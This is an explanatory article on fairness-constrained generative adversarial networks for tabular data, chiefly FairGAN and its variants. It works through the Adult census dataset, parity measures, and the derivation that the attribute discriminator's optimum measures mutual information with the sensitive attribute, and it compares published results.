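# Fairness-constrained generative models for tabular data: using an adversary to make generated records independent of a sensitive attribute

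## Tabular records, sensitive attributes and generative adversarial networks

Fairness-constrained generative models are machine-learning systems meant to produce artificial data that resembles a real dataset but carries no information about a sensitive attribute of the people in it, such as sex or race. For tabular data, the output is a table with one row per fictitious person and one column per characteristic. An organisation might publish this table in place of its real records, or train a classifier on it in the hope that the classifier will treat men and women alike.

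The best-known design is FairGAN (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2018). It extends a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained in competition with each other, by adding a third network trained to recover the sensitive attribute from the generated rows. The fairness terms and the generative methods both predate FairGAN, and both are easiest to follow using the table from its experiments.

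### The Adult census table

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* dataset (1996) has 48,842 rows, each describing one person in the United States by 14 attributes, including age, education, occupation, marital status, weekly working hours, race and sex. The task is to predict the label, Y, which is 1 if the person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year and 0 otherwise. Sex is the sensitive attribute, S, with S = 1 for men and S = 0 for women, and the other attributes are the features, X. This choice of S is a convention, and other researchers use race or age.

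According to the *uci census codebook* that accompanies the data, 23.93% of the rows lie above the income line. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) lists 32,650 men and 16,192 women in the data. Xu, Yuan and colleagues measured a difference of 0.1989 between the shares of men and women above the line. Given the overall proportions, this means roughly 31% of men and 11% of women are above it. Such a difference in favourable outcomes is called a parity gap. It is a data gap when it concerns the labels in a table, and a classifier gap when it concerns a classifier's predictions.

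Researchers still use Adult, though it is old and peculiar. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) relies on it and describes it as arguably the most studied benchmark in machine learning. Its main problem is the 50,000-dollar income threshold. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the rows to a 1994 supplement of the Current Population Survey and rebuilt the table with exact incomes. In that year 50,000 dollars was the 76th percentile of income overall but the 89th among women, so a classifier can do well on women by predicting a low income for nearly all of them. An ordinary logistic regression is right for 92.7% of the women, against 85% of everyone. When Ding and colleagues lowered the threshold to about 25,000 dollars, equalising the groups' outcomes reduced accuracy considerably more than it did near 50,000. A fairness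 method that loses little accuracy on Adult may therefore owe part of that result to the choice of threshold.

### Proxies, and why deleting the column is not enough

Deleting the sex column before fitting a classifier usually doesn't remove the information it holds, because other features encode it too. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) reject this approach, known as "fairness through unawareness", for that reason in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

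In the Adult dataset, other columns clearly re-encode sex. The "relationship" column contains the values Husband and Wife, which reveal the sex of a large part of the married population. The clues are weaker for everyone else, but they can be combined. Le Quy and colleagues found that men who work more than 40 hours a week outnumber women who do so by about seven to one, although the table has only two men for every woman. Xu, Yuan and colleagues measured the combined effect by training a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier based on a weighted sum of the columns, to predict sex from the other features. Its error rate, averaged over the two groups, was 15.4%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

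A proxy is a feature other than S that helps to predict S. Postal codes are the standard example for race. Le Quy and colleagues warn that removing every correlated feature might drastically reduce the usefulness of the data. In Adult, for example, education and working hours both vary with sex, and both are among the better reasons why one person earns more than another. Limiting this loss is much of the appeal of using a generative model to rewrite the columns instead of dropping them.

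The FairGAN paper uses two terms from American law, disparate treatment and disparate impact, for the two ways S can affect a decision. As Feldman, Friedler and colleagues explain in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), disparate treatment is intended or direct discrimination, while disparate impact occurs when a procedure that looks neutral produces widely different outcomes for different groups. The founding case for disparate impact, Griggs v. Duke Power Co., concerned an employer that selected staff by intelligence tests and high-school diplomas, both of which correlated with race.

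The longer version of *FairGAN* defines disparate treatment as discriminatory outcomes that come from explicit use of S, and disparate impact as discriminatory outcomes that come through proxies. It considers a generated table free of disparate treatment if its labels do not correlate with its S column, and free of disparate impact if its features cannot predict S. This stretches the legal meaning a good deal, because courts look at the effects of an actual selection process, and an employer can sometimes defend a disparate impact as a business necessity. In the FairGAN literature, "free from disparate impact" is safest read as a statement about how well the features predict S.

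### Measures of fairness

Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires that both groups receive the favourable outcome at the same rate. For the labels in a table the condition is

$$P(Y=1\mid S=1)=P(Y=1\mid S=0),$$

and the data gap is the left side minus the right. For a classifier η, which maps a person's features to a prediction, the corresponding difference is

$$\text{classifier gap}=P(\eta(X)=1\mid S=1)-P(\eta(X)=1\mid S=0).$$

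FairGAN aims for statistical parity, a measure with well-known weaknesses. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) constructs cases in which parity holds but the result is blatantly unfair to an individual. Hardt and colleagues add that a lender could satisfy parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. They also point out that a perfect predictor violates parity whenever the rate of true outcomes differs between the groups. On the Adult dataset, a classifier that made no mistakes would have a parity gap of 0.1989.

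Their alternative, equalized odds, compares the groups separately among people with the same true outcome. Writing Ŷ for the prediction, it requires

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid S=1,Y=y)=P(\hat Y=1\mid S=0,Y=y)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

On Adult, equalized odds requires the classifier to recognise high earners at the same rate among men and women, and to mistake low earners for high earners at the same rate. A weaker version, equal opportunity, keeps only the first requirement. Both criteria treat the recorded labels as correct, so a classifier that reproduces them exactly will pass even if past discrimination shaped who earned what.

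The third measure concerns information about S and ignores Y altogether. Let f be any rule that guesses S from X. Its balanced error rate is the average of its error rates in the two groups:

$$\mathrm{BER}(f)=\tfrac12\Big(P[f(X)=0\mid S=1]+P[f(X)=1\mid S=0]\Big).$$

The averaging matters because the groups differ in size. A rule that always predicts "man" is wrong for only a third of the rows in Adult, but its balanced error rate is 0.5, the same as random guessing. Feldman and colleagues call a dataset ε-fair if every possible rule has a balanced error rate above ε.

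Their proof also ties this measure to the parity gap, and the step is short. Suppose a classifier gives the favourable outcome to a share π₁ of men and π₀ of women. Now use its decisions to guess sex, answering "man" whenever the outcome is favourable. This guess is wrong for 1 − π₁ of the men and π₀ of the women, so

$$\mathrm{BER}=\frac{1-(\pi_1-\pi_0)}{2}=\frac{1-\text{classifier gap}}{2}.$$

Any classifier with a large gap is therefore also a good detector of S, and the reverse is also true. The rule that guessed sex in Adult with a balanced error rate of 0.1538 would have a gap of 1 − 2 × 0.1538, or about 0.69, if a lender used it to approve loans. So if no rule can guess S from X better than chance, no classifier that uses only X can have a gap, whatever label it was meant to predict. This guarantee covers only records from the same distribution as the test records, which is easy to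 overlook when the test records are artificial.

### Synthetic tables

Most people who generate synthetic tables do so because they hold records that would be useful to others but that they cannot share, rather than out of concern for fairness. *Synthetic Tabular Data* (Cormode, Maddock and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of customers' purchases and hospital patients' conditions, where privacy law and promises to the people concerned restrict sharing. *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (Challagundla, Dorodchi and colleagues, 2025) adds that real data is expensive to collect and may contain too few examples of events such as fraud for a classifier to learn from, whereas a fitted generator can produce any number of rows.

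Cormode and colleagues point out that generated rows can leak information about real individuals if they lie very close to the original records. This is a separate problem from hiding a sensitive attribute, because a table could be useless for predicting sex and still contain a near-copy of somebody's record.

A common way to check whether a synthetic table is useful is to train a classifier on the generated rows and test it on real rows that the generator never saw. In *Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN*, Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2019) use this as one of their two main criteria. The other is whether the columns follow the same joint distribution as in the original table. Xu, Yuan and colleagues also tried training and testing on synthetic rows alone, but they regard only the test on real rows as meaningful in practice, because the eventual decisions will be about real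 people.

### Generative adversarial networks

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method with an analogy. Counterfeiters try to pass fake money, the police try to detect it, and the contest improves both until nobody can tell the fake notes from real ones. The counterfeiter is the generator, G, a neural network that turns a vector of random numbers, z, into an artificial record. The police are the discriminator, D, a second network that takes a record and estimates the probability that it is real.

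1. Draw a batch of random vectors and pass them through G to obtain generated records.
2. Feed D these records together with a batch of real ones.
3. Adjust D so that its output rises for the real records and falls for the generated ones.
4. Adjust G so that D's output rises for the generated records.

Step 4 works because both networks are differentiable. By backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, one can trace D's output back through the record and compute which small changes to G's parameters would have made that record more convincing. In a single formula, the two networks play the game

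$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))],$$

where 𝔼 stands for an average, the first over real records x and the second over random vectors z. D makes the sum large by answering near 1 for real records and near 0 for generated ones, and G makes it small by spoiling the second term.

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator returns P_data(x) / (P_data(x) + P_G(x)), the share of records at the point x that are real. Goodfellow and colleagues substituted this into the formula and found that what remains for G to minimise is

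$$-\log 4+2\cdot\mathrm{JSD}(P_{\text{data}}\,\|\,P_G).$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only when they are the same. The game therefore has one solution, at which the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data and the discriminator outputs ½ for every record. The proof assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. In practice, training is not guaranteed to reach this solution. One common failure is mode collapse, in which G maps many different random vectors to nearly the same record.

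This solution is bad for fairness, because the parity gap and every proxy for S are properties of the joint distribution of X, Y and S, and a generator that matches the distribution reproduces them too. An ordinary generative adversarial network that Xu, Yuan and colleagues trained on Adult reproduced most of the disparity. Its tables had an average parity gap of 0.1798, compared with 0.1989 in the original data. Linear support vector machines trained on those tables had a gap of 0.1712 when tested on real people, compared with 0.1784 for one trained on real data.

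Generative adversarial networks also suit tables less well than images, chiefly because tables have categorical columns. The small adjustments of step 4 can make a pixel slightly brighter, but they cannot make an occupation slightly more like Sales. The usual workaround represents each category as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and lets the generator output fractions that sum to 1. Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues point out that the discriminator can then identify a fake by its fractions alone, without learning whether the row makes sense. Rare categories are also a problem. In the datasets they examined, 636 of 1,048 categorical columns had one value in more than 90% of the rows. If a generator never produces the rarer values, the overall distribution changes so little that it barely affects the discriminator's output. FairGAN handles discrete values with an autoencoder,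 an additional network that translates between categories and continuous numbers.

### Four aims, and where the adversary came from

Xu, Yuan and colleagues set four requirements for a fair synthetic table. Two apply to the table itself and two to classifiers trained on it and then applied to real data.

| Aim | Requirement | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Data utility | The table preserves the general relationship between features and label | Distance between the real and generated distributions |
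| Data fairness | The table contains no discrimination | Data gap |
| Classification utility | Classifiers that learn from the table are accurate on real records | Accuracy, train on synthetic and test on real |
| Classification fairness | The same classifiers do not discriminate on real records | Classifier gap, train on synthetic and test on real |

Success on one of these is little evidence of success on the others. An exact copy of Adult has perfect data utility but fails on data fairness. The naive method that the paper uses for comparison trains an ordinary adversarial network on X and Y only, then fills in the sex column at random. The resulting tables look fair, with an average data gap of 0.0025, and linear support vector machines trained on them have a gap of only 0.0018 when tested on synthetic rows. On real records, the gap is 0.1580. Filling in the column at random broke the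 link between sex and everything else in the synthetic table, but the features kept their real distribution, including proxies for sex, and the classifiers learned from those proxies.

Meeting the fourth aim therefore means changing the features themselves, using a technique that came from work on representations. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) trained a network to convert each person's record into a list of numbers from which a classifier could still predict the label. At the same time, they trained a second network, the adversary, to predict S from those numbers, and trained the first network to make it fail. They tested the method on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and traced the idea of learning against a predictor back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. FairGAN applies the same kind of adversary to generated rows, as an attribute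 discriminator alongside the realism discriminator. In Edwards and Storkey's method, every real person's record passes through the censoring network before reaching the classifier, whereas a classifier trained on synthetic rows receives real records unaltered, with their proxies for S intact.

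## How a second discriminator pushes generated records toward independence

FairGAN has three networks, and its behaviour depends largely on which columns each one receives. The generator receives random numbers and a value of S. The realism discriminator, D₁, receives whole records, including S, and estimates the probability that each is real. The attribute discriminator, D₂, receives generated records without S and estimates the probability that S was 1.

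### From a random draw to a finished record

To produce an artificial row, Xu and colleagues first draw s at its real frequency. For Adult this gives s = 1, a man, about 67% of the time. They then draw a vector of random numbers, z, and pass both to the generator, which returns the remaining columns:

$$(\hat x,\hat y)=G(z,s).$$

The finished row is (x̂, ŷ, s). Because the generator receives s as an input, it cannot shrink the difference between the groups by producing only men. An artificial person's sex is only that input value, so D₂ has to predict from the output which of the two values the generator received.

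G has two parts. The first turns z and s into a list of continuous numbers, and the second, a decoder, turns those numbers into columns such as occupation and working hours. This design comes from medGAN, an earlier network for generating patient records. The decoder comes from an autoencoder that learned to compress and rebuild real rows, so it may carry over associations with sex. Xu and colleagues therefore keep adjusting the decoder during the main training instead of freezing it. From here on, "generator" means both parts.

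The generator could most easily fool D₂ by ignoring s, but D₁ could then more easily identify its records as generated, because D₁ receives s along with the other columns. For example, a generated woman whose relationship is Husband looks nothing like the women in the real data. The generator therefore has to use s to fool D₁ while keeping traces of it out of the columns that D₂ examines. D₂ is trained only to distinguish generated men from generated women and never receives real records, so its training does not take into account how clearly sex shows in real people's features.

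*Fairness GAN*, also from 2018, feeds the protected attribute to its generator as FairGAN does, but outputs an image and a decision, such as a loan approval. Its goal is parity in the decisions, while keeping the features and decisions within each group close to the real ones. FairGAN's goal is stricter, since nothing in the row may depend on S. In a successor called FairGAN+, Xu and colleagues sample s and the label independently, each from its real frequency, so the generator produces only the features. Any parity gap in the artificial labels is then due to chance. In the original FairGAN, the generator also produces the label, and only D₂ keeps it from depending on S.

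### The objective

Two value functions describe the two contests. The first is the ordinary adversarial game, with s as one more column:

$$V_1=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,s)\sim P_{\text{data}}}[\log D_1(x,y,s)]+\mathbb{E}_{(\hat x,\hat y,s)\sim P_G}[\log(1-D_1(\hat x,\hat y,s))].$$

The second has the same form, but artificial men take the place of real records and artificial women the place of generated ones:

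$$V_2=\mathbb{E}_{(\hat x,\hat y)\sim P_G(x,y\mid s=1)}[\log D_2(\hat x,\hat y)]+\mathbb{E}_{(\hat x,\hat y)\sim P_G(x,y\mid s=0)}[\log(1-D_2(\hat x,\hat y))].$$

D₂ makes V₂ large by answering near 1 for artificial men and near 0 for artificial women. The full game is

$$\min_G\max_{D_1,D_2}\;V_1+\lambda V_2,$$

where λ is the fairness weight. At λ = 0 the second contest has no effect and the generator simply learns to imitate the data, proxies included. Xu and colleagues used λ = 1 in their main experiments, and raising it trades realism for fairness.

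### One training iteration

Training starts with the autoencoder alone, for 200 passes through the real data. The main loop then repeats the steps below, in the order of the paper's Algorithm 1.

1. Draw a batch of m real records with all their columns.
2. Generate m records, drawing s at its real frequency each time.
3. Adjust D₁ to raise V₁.
4. Adjust the generator to lower V₁.
5. Generate two new batches, one of m records with s = 1 and one of m records with s = 0.
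6. Adjust D₂ to raise V₂.
7. Adjust the generator to lower V₂.

Each iteration updates the generator twice. Step 4 makes the generated records more like the real data, and step 7 makes the two groups of generated records harder to tell apart. These updates often conflict. For example, if generated men work long hours more often than generated women, step 7 reduces the difference, but step 4 restores some of it because men in the real data work longer hours.

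Step 2 draws s in the groups' real proportions, because D₁ could otherwise use the excess of women to help distinguish generated records from real ones. Step 5 draws the groups in equal numbers so that, as with the balanced error rate, always guessing "man" gives no advantage. If the second discriminator can't infer s from the records, its best output is then 0.5.

In the conference version, Xu and colleagues define step 7 of the printed procedure by the formula for V₂ alone, without λ. To match the objective, an implementation has to multiply the generator's adjustment at that step by λ, which makes no difference when λ = 1.

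They also delayed the second contest, running only steps 1 to 4 for the first 2,000 passes and all seven steps for the next 2,000. By the time D₂'s training begins, the generator already imitates the real data, so its records contain plenty of clues to sex that it then has to unlearn.

### The best possible attribute discriminator

What V₂ asks of the generator becomes clear once D₂ is as good as it can be. Hold the generator fixed and write r for a record (x, y) without its S column. Let p₁(r) be the probability that the generator produces r when s = 1, and p₀(r) the probability when s = 0. For discrete columns V₂ is then a sum over all possible records:

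$$V_2=\sum_r\Big[p_1(r)\log D_2(r)+p_0(r)\log(1-D_2(r))\Big].$$

D₂'s answer for one record appears in only one term of the sum, so each answer can take its best value separately. Setting the derivative of that term to zero gives

$$\frac{p_1(r)}{D_2(r)}-\frac{p_0(r)}{1-D_2(r)}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D_2^*(r)=\frac{p_1(r)}{p_1(r)+p_0(r)}.$$

Suppose that 30 in every 1,000 generated records for men and 10 in every 1,000 for women have the same row. The discriminator's best answer for that row is 30/40, or 0.75, which is the share of men among the records that have it when the groups are equal in size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, identifies this ratio in the original adversarial game as the Bayes classifier for telling two samples apart, meaning no other rule can do better with the same information. Where the row is equally common in both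 groups, so that p₁(r) = p₀(r), the best answer is 0.5.

The same argument applied to D₁ gives the ratio that Goodfellow and colleagues found for ordinary adversarial networks, with s as part of the record.

### What remains for the generator to minimise

Next, put D₂* back into V₂. Let m(r) be the average of p₁(r) and p₀(r), so that the denominator p₁(r) + p₀(r) is 2m(r). Each of the two logarithms then contains a −log 2, and taking these out leaves

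$$V_2^*=-2\log 2+\mathbb{E}_{r\sim p_1}\!\left[\log\frac{p_1(r)}{m(r)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{r\sim p_0}\!\left[\log\frac{p_0(r)}{m(r)}\right].$$

Each of the two averages is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one distribution lies from a reference distribution. Half their sum is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. As *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is asymmetric, so its value changes when the two distributions swap places. The Jensen-Shannon version avoids this by comparing both distributions with the one halfway between them, and its value always lies between 0 and log 2. The result is

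$$V_2^*=-\log 4+2\cdot\mathrm{JSD}\big(P_G(x,y\mid s=1)\,\|\,P_G(x,y\mid s=0)\big).$$

With natural logarithms, V₂* ranges from −1.386, when the two groups have identical distributions, to 0, when s can be determined from every record.

V₁ reduces in the same way to −log 4 plus twice the divergence between the real and generated tables. Adding the two with their weights gives the quantity that the generator faces:

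$$-(1+\lambda)\log 4+2\cdot\mathrm{JSD}\big(P_{\text{data}}(x,y,s)\,\|\,P_G(x,y,s)\big)+2\lambda\cdot\mathrm{JSD}\big(P_G(x,y\mid s=1)\,\|\,P_G(x,y\mid s=0)\big).$$

Theorem 1 in the longer version of the FairGAN paper mistakenly gives the constant as −(2+λ) log 4. At λ = 1, this equals −4.16, but the correct value is −2.77. The error affects nothing else, because the constant doesn't involve the generator and so doesn't change where the minimum lies.

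For any table that needs fairness treatment, the two divergences cannot both be zero, because a perfect copy keeps the real difference between men and women. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and their theorem relies instead on the convexity of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which gives the weighted sum a single lowest value. At that point, the generated records are less realistic than a perfect copy and still depend somewhat on S.

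### Why the realism discriminator receives S

D₁ sees the S column, even though the generator is supposed to hide it, because otherwise the generator could leave proxies for sex in the features. Xu and colleagues tried the alternative in a model they call NaïveFairGAN-II, in which D₂ works as before but D₁ sees only x and y. The two aims then no longer conflict, because the generator can satisfy both completely by giving each group the same distribution, the average of the real men's and the real women's. This amounts to shuffling the S column, which leaves the proxies in place, just as the naive method of filling in the column at random did.

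Xu and colleagues compared NaïveFairGAN-II and FairGAN on a toy table with one numerical feature. Half of the values came from a normal distribution centred on 1, with s = 1, and half from one centred on 3, with s = 0. NaïveFairGAN-II gave both groups nearly the same distribution, with peaks near both centres. FairGAN gave each group roughly a single peak, with similar means. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that FairGAN revises the features, whereas NaïveFairGAN-II only mixes up the labels attached to them.

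The objective only partly supports this reading. As λ grows, FairGAN also has to give both groups nearly the same distribution, and the best common distribution under the realism term is the one closest to the two real ones. For two groups of equal size that barely overlap, this is very nearly the half-and-half mixture again. The paper gives the spread of each toy group as 0.5. If this is a standard deviation, the groups do barely overlap, and the single peak probably came from how these particular networks trained, not from the objective.

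### The second divergence as mutual information

The mutual information between two quantities measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero only when they are independent. It is closely connected to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, as a short derivation in *The Representation Jensen-Rényi Divergence* (2021) shows. Toss a fair coin L to choose between two distributions, P and Q, and draw Z from the chosen one. Writing H for entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty,

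$$I(Z;L)=H(Z)-\tfrac12\big[H(Z\mid L=0)+H(Z\mid L=1)\big]=\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

Step 5 of the training procedure has the same effect as the coin, because it takes equally many records from each group. Let Z be a generated record without its S column and let L be S. The second divergence in FairGAN's objective is then the mutual information between the record and the sensitive attribute, in a table with as many women as men. It can be read off from the best discriminator's score, since

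$$I\big((X,Y);S\big)=\log 2+\tfrac12V_2^*.$$

When this quantity is zero, p₁(r) equals p₀(r) for every possible record, and X and Y together are independent of S. This is a stronger condition than each column being independent of S on its own. For example, suppose half of the men and half of the women in a table have a degree, and half of each group work long hours. If the men who work long hours are those with a degree, and the women who work long hours are those without one, then neither column alone carries any information about sex, but the two together determine it. A discriminator that takes whole rows as input can detect this pattern, which a comparison of column averages would miss.

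If the whole record is independent of the sensitive attribute, it also satisfies every group measure introduced so far, but only on generated records. This includes equalized odds, which needs no separate term because any classifier that uses only X has equal error rates among artificial men and artificial women with the same label.

A generated Adult table is two-thirds men, so the coin is not fair there. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FR-Train*, proved a version of the result that covers this case. Their method trains a classifier, not a generator, and its discriminator tries to recover the sensitive attribute from the classifier's predictions. The algebra is the same when a whole record R takes the place of the prediction:

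$$I(S;R)=\max_{D}\;\sum_s P(s)\,\mathbb{E}_{R\mid s}\big[\log D_s(R)\big]+H(S).$$

Here D_s(R) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to group s, and these probabilities sum to 1 across all groups. The result therefore also covers attributes with more than two values, such as race. Unequal group sizes change the amount of mutual information, but it is still zero only when all groups have the same distribution. So if the best possible D₂ does no better than chance on equal batches, the generated records are also independent of sex in the table that is two-thirds male.

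### A table with one column

The simplest case has a single yes-or-no column, x, and no label. Suppose x = 1 means long working hours, and the generator sets x = 1 for 80% of artificial men and 20% of artificial women.

The best D₂ outputs 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8 when x = 1, and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.2 when x = 0. These outputs match the generator's probabilities only because those probabilities add up to 1. If 40% of the women had long hours, the outputs would be 0.67 and 0.25. With the original figures, the men and the women each contribute 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.500 to V₂, so V₂ is about −1.001 and the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193. In a table with Adult's proportions of men and women, the mutual information would be about 0.172.

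| P(x=1) for men and women | Best D₂ output at x=1 and x=0 | V₂ | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.80 and 0.20 | −1.001 | 0.193 |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.65 and 0.35 | −1.295 | 0.046 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.55 and 0.45 | −1.376 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | −1.386 | 0 |

At step 7 the generator lowers V₂ while D₂ stays fixed. An artificial man contributes log 0.8 to V₂ if x = 1 and log 0.2, which is lower, if x = 0, so the generator produces fewer men with long hours. An artificial woman contributes log(1 − 0.8) if x = 1 and log(1 − 0.2) if x = 0. The first is lower, so the generator produces more women with long hours. The probabilities of long hours for men and women move toward each other, and each shift of 0.01 in either one lowers V₂ by about 0.014.

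If D₂ stayed fixed, however, nothing would stop this movement at 0.5. The generator could continue until no man and every woman had long hours. Against the old D₂, this would score 2 log 0.2, or −3.22, far below the −1.386 of independence. Yet x would reveal sex perfectly, with the roles reversed. D₂ prevents this by adjusting again in the next iteration. Once the generator has reached 0.65 and 0.35, the best D₂ outputs 0.65 and 0.35, and its push on the generator is less than half as strong. At 0.5 and 0.5, it outputs 0.5 for everyone and the push disappears.

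The penalty shrinks much faster than the gap between the groups. As the last column of the table shows, reducing the gap from 0.6 to 0.1 lowers the mutual information from 0.193 to 0.005, a factor of almost 40. A small remaining dependence therefore adds very little to the generator's loss, while D₁ still pushes the generator toward the gap in the real data. Suppose the real figures are also 0.8 and 0.2, the groups are equal in size and λ is 1. The sum of the two divergences is then lowest when the generator produces about 0.56 and 0.44, so a gap of roughly 0.13 remains even with perfect discriminators.

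### What the derivation assumes

Like the proof for ordinary adversarial networks, this derivation assumes that the discriminators reach their optimum after every change to the generator. In practice, each iteration updates each discriminator once and the generator twice. Goodfellow and colleagues considered full optimisation at every step too computationally demanding, and argued that a discriminator stays near its optimum as long as the generator changes slowly enough. Since V₂* is a maximum, a D₂ below its optimum understates the dependence, and log 2 + ½V₂ is then only a lower bound on the mutual information. Outputs near 0.5 can mean either that the records are independent of S or that this D₂ does not detect the dependence, and distinguishing the two requires a separate test.

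Real discriminators also lack the unlimited capacity the proof assumes. Those Xu and colleagues used had two hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the original result as a statement about whole populations, not finite samples. Limited data is a problem mainly for D₁, which can only learn from the rows in the real table and might memorise them if trained for too long. D₂ is less affected because it learns from generated records, and the generator can always produce more.

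The proof of convergence also does not cover the training of a neural network. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the generated distribution converges when each update changes the distribution directly, because the objective is convex in that distribution. FairGAN's weighted sum is also convex in the distribution, but training changes the network's weights, and as a function of those weights the objective can have many points where progress stops.

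Weak gradients are another difficulty. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that a generator learns little early in training, when the discriminator easily identifies its output as fake, because log(1 − D) is then almost flat. They suggested maximising log D instead, which has the same solution but gives a stronger signal. V₂ has the same weakness. At step 7, the signal reaches the generator through D₂'s output, and for a generated male record its strength is proportional to 1 − D₂. The signal is therefore 40 times weaker when D₂ is 0.99 than when it is 0.6. As a result, the records whose sex is easiest to detect can change the generator least.

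## What the discriminators see and how they are trained

What becomes independent of S depends on which columns each discriminator receives. The five designs below differ mainly in those inputs. The last, GANSan, rewrites real people's records instead of generating new ones (Aïvodji, Bidet and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial training approach for local data debiasing*).

| Design | Input for guessing S | Input for judging realism |
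|---|---|---|
| FairGAN | Generated features and label | Whole record, including S |
| NaïveFairGAN-II | Generated features and label | Features and label, without S |
| Fairness GAN | Label only | Image alone, and image with label |
| FairGAN+ | Features and label; separately, a classifier's prediction | Whole record, including S |
| GANSan | Rewritten features and label | No discriminator; distance from the original record |

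### A realism discriminator without the S column

Hiding S from D₁, as in NaïveFairGAN-II, leads the generator to shuffle the S column. Write q₁ and q₀ for the real distributions of men and women, and p₁ and p₀ for the generated ones. In the appendix to the FairGAN paper, Xu and colleagues give the solution as

$$p_1=p_0=\tfrac12\,(q_1+q_0).$$

At this point both discriminators output ½ for every record, so training appears to have succeeded completely. (The appendix gives the minimum as −4 log 4, but six terms of log ½ add up to −3 log 4.) Because the formula gives the two groups equal weight, 21% of the artificial people in Adult would be high earners, compared with 24% in the real table.

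Classifiers trained on such tables had a gap of 0.158 on real people. The gap was the same with NaïveFairGAN-I, Xu and colleagues' name for filling in the sex column at random, so the second discriminator did no better than random values. Xu and colleagues also could not compute a balanced error rate for either kind of table, because the sex column is arbitrary and the artificial people have no other sex to predict.

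### An adversary that sees only the label

*Fairness GAN* starts from an auxiliary-classifier network, a design for generating images of a requested class. Its discriminator has an extra output that guesses the class from the image, and the generator gains when that guess is right. In Fairness GAN the class is the sensitive attribute, and another output guesses S from the label alone. Apart from the realism terms, the generator minimises

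$$-\,\mathbb{E}[\log P(S=s\mid\hat X)]+\mathbb{E}[\log P(S=s\mid\hat Y)].$$

The signs are opposite, so the generator is rewarded when the image reveals S and penalized when the label does. A generated woman therefore has to look like a woman to a classifier trained on real photographs, which prevents the shuffling of NaïveFairGAN-II even though neither realism output receives S. The features also still contain many proxies for S as a result.

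The printed objective also differs from FairGAN's because it trains the part that predicts S from the label only on real data. That part therefore does not adapt as the generated labels change, so only the realism terms keep the generator from overcorrecting and reversing the association between S and the label.

The main test used 202,599 photographs of celebrities, with gender as S and a paid annotator's judgement of "attractive" as Y. Classifiers trained on real or generated images then rated real ones. The reported figure for demographic parity fell from 0.0447 to 0.0263, but it measures the difference between the groups' error rates, not between their rates of favourable outcomes. The actual parity gap, calculated from the published error rates, fell from 0.50 to 0.39, while the overall error rate rose from 20% to 29%. A classifier trained on the original images rated about 71% of women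 and 21% of men attractive, compared with about 71% and 32% after training on the generated images. A gap this large is unsurprising because the images still show gender.

### Adding a classifier and a third discriminator

FairGAN+ keeps both of FairGAN's discriminators and trains a classifier, η, alongside the generator. A third discriminator, D₃, tries to recover S from the classifier's prediction:

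$$V_3=\mathbb{E}_{x\mid s=1}[\log D_3(\eta(x))]+\mathbb{E}_{x\mid s=0}[\log(1-D_3(\eta(x)))].$$

The full game is V₁ + λV₂ + μV₃, plus a term that rewards correct predictions on real and generated records. The weight λ controls how strongly the game enforces fairness in the generated table, and μ controls how strongly it enforces fairness in the classifier. The prediction term also rewards the generator, which encourages it to produce records whose features fit their labels.

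In this form, D₃ enforces statistical parity. For equalized odds, it also receives the true label, so it compares men and women who have the same outcome. For equal opportunity, it compares only those with Y = 1. FairGAN's D₂ can't impose either condition on real people because it never receives a classifier's predictions for their records.

Xu and colleagues trained each model five times on Adult, with λ = μ = 1 and logistic regression as the classifier, and tested on real records. Their comparison includes adversarial debiasing, which trains a classifier on real data against an adversary, without generating a table.

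| Classifier | Classifier gap | Difference in true positive rates | Difference in false positive rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on real data | 0.183 | 0.102 | 0.075 | 84.5% |
| Trained on FairGAN's tables | 0.090 | 0.147 | 0.036 | 82.6% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.076 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 79.0% |
| FairGAN+, for parity | 0.014 | not reported | not reported | 81.8% |
| FairGAN+, for equalized odds | not reported | 0.031 | 0.025 | 82.2% |

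FairGAN's tables halved the parity gap but widened the difference in true positive rates compared with real data. High-earning women became even less likely than high-earning men to be correctly classified as high earners. FairGAN+ corrected both problems with little loss of accuracy.

However, that success does not extend beyond the classifier to other models trained on the table. The balanced error rate for guessing sex from the generated features was 0.387, against 0.386 for FairGAN, so the extra networks did not make sex any harder to guess. In the equalized-odds version, the error rate was only 0.321. These figures support an improvement only in the classifier, although Xu and colleagues argue that training the two parts together improves both.

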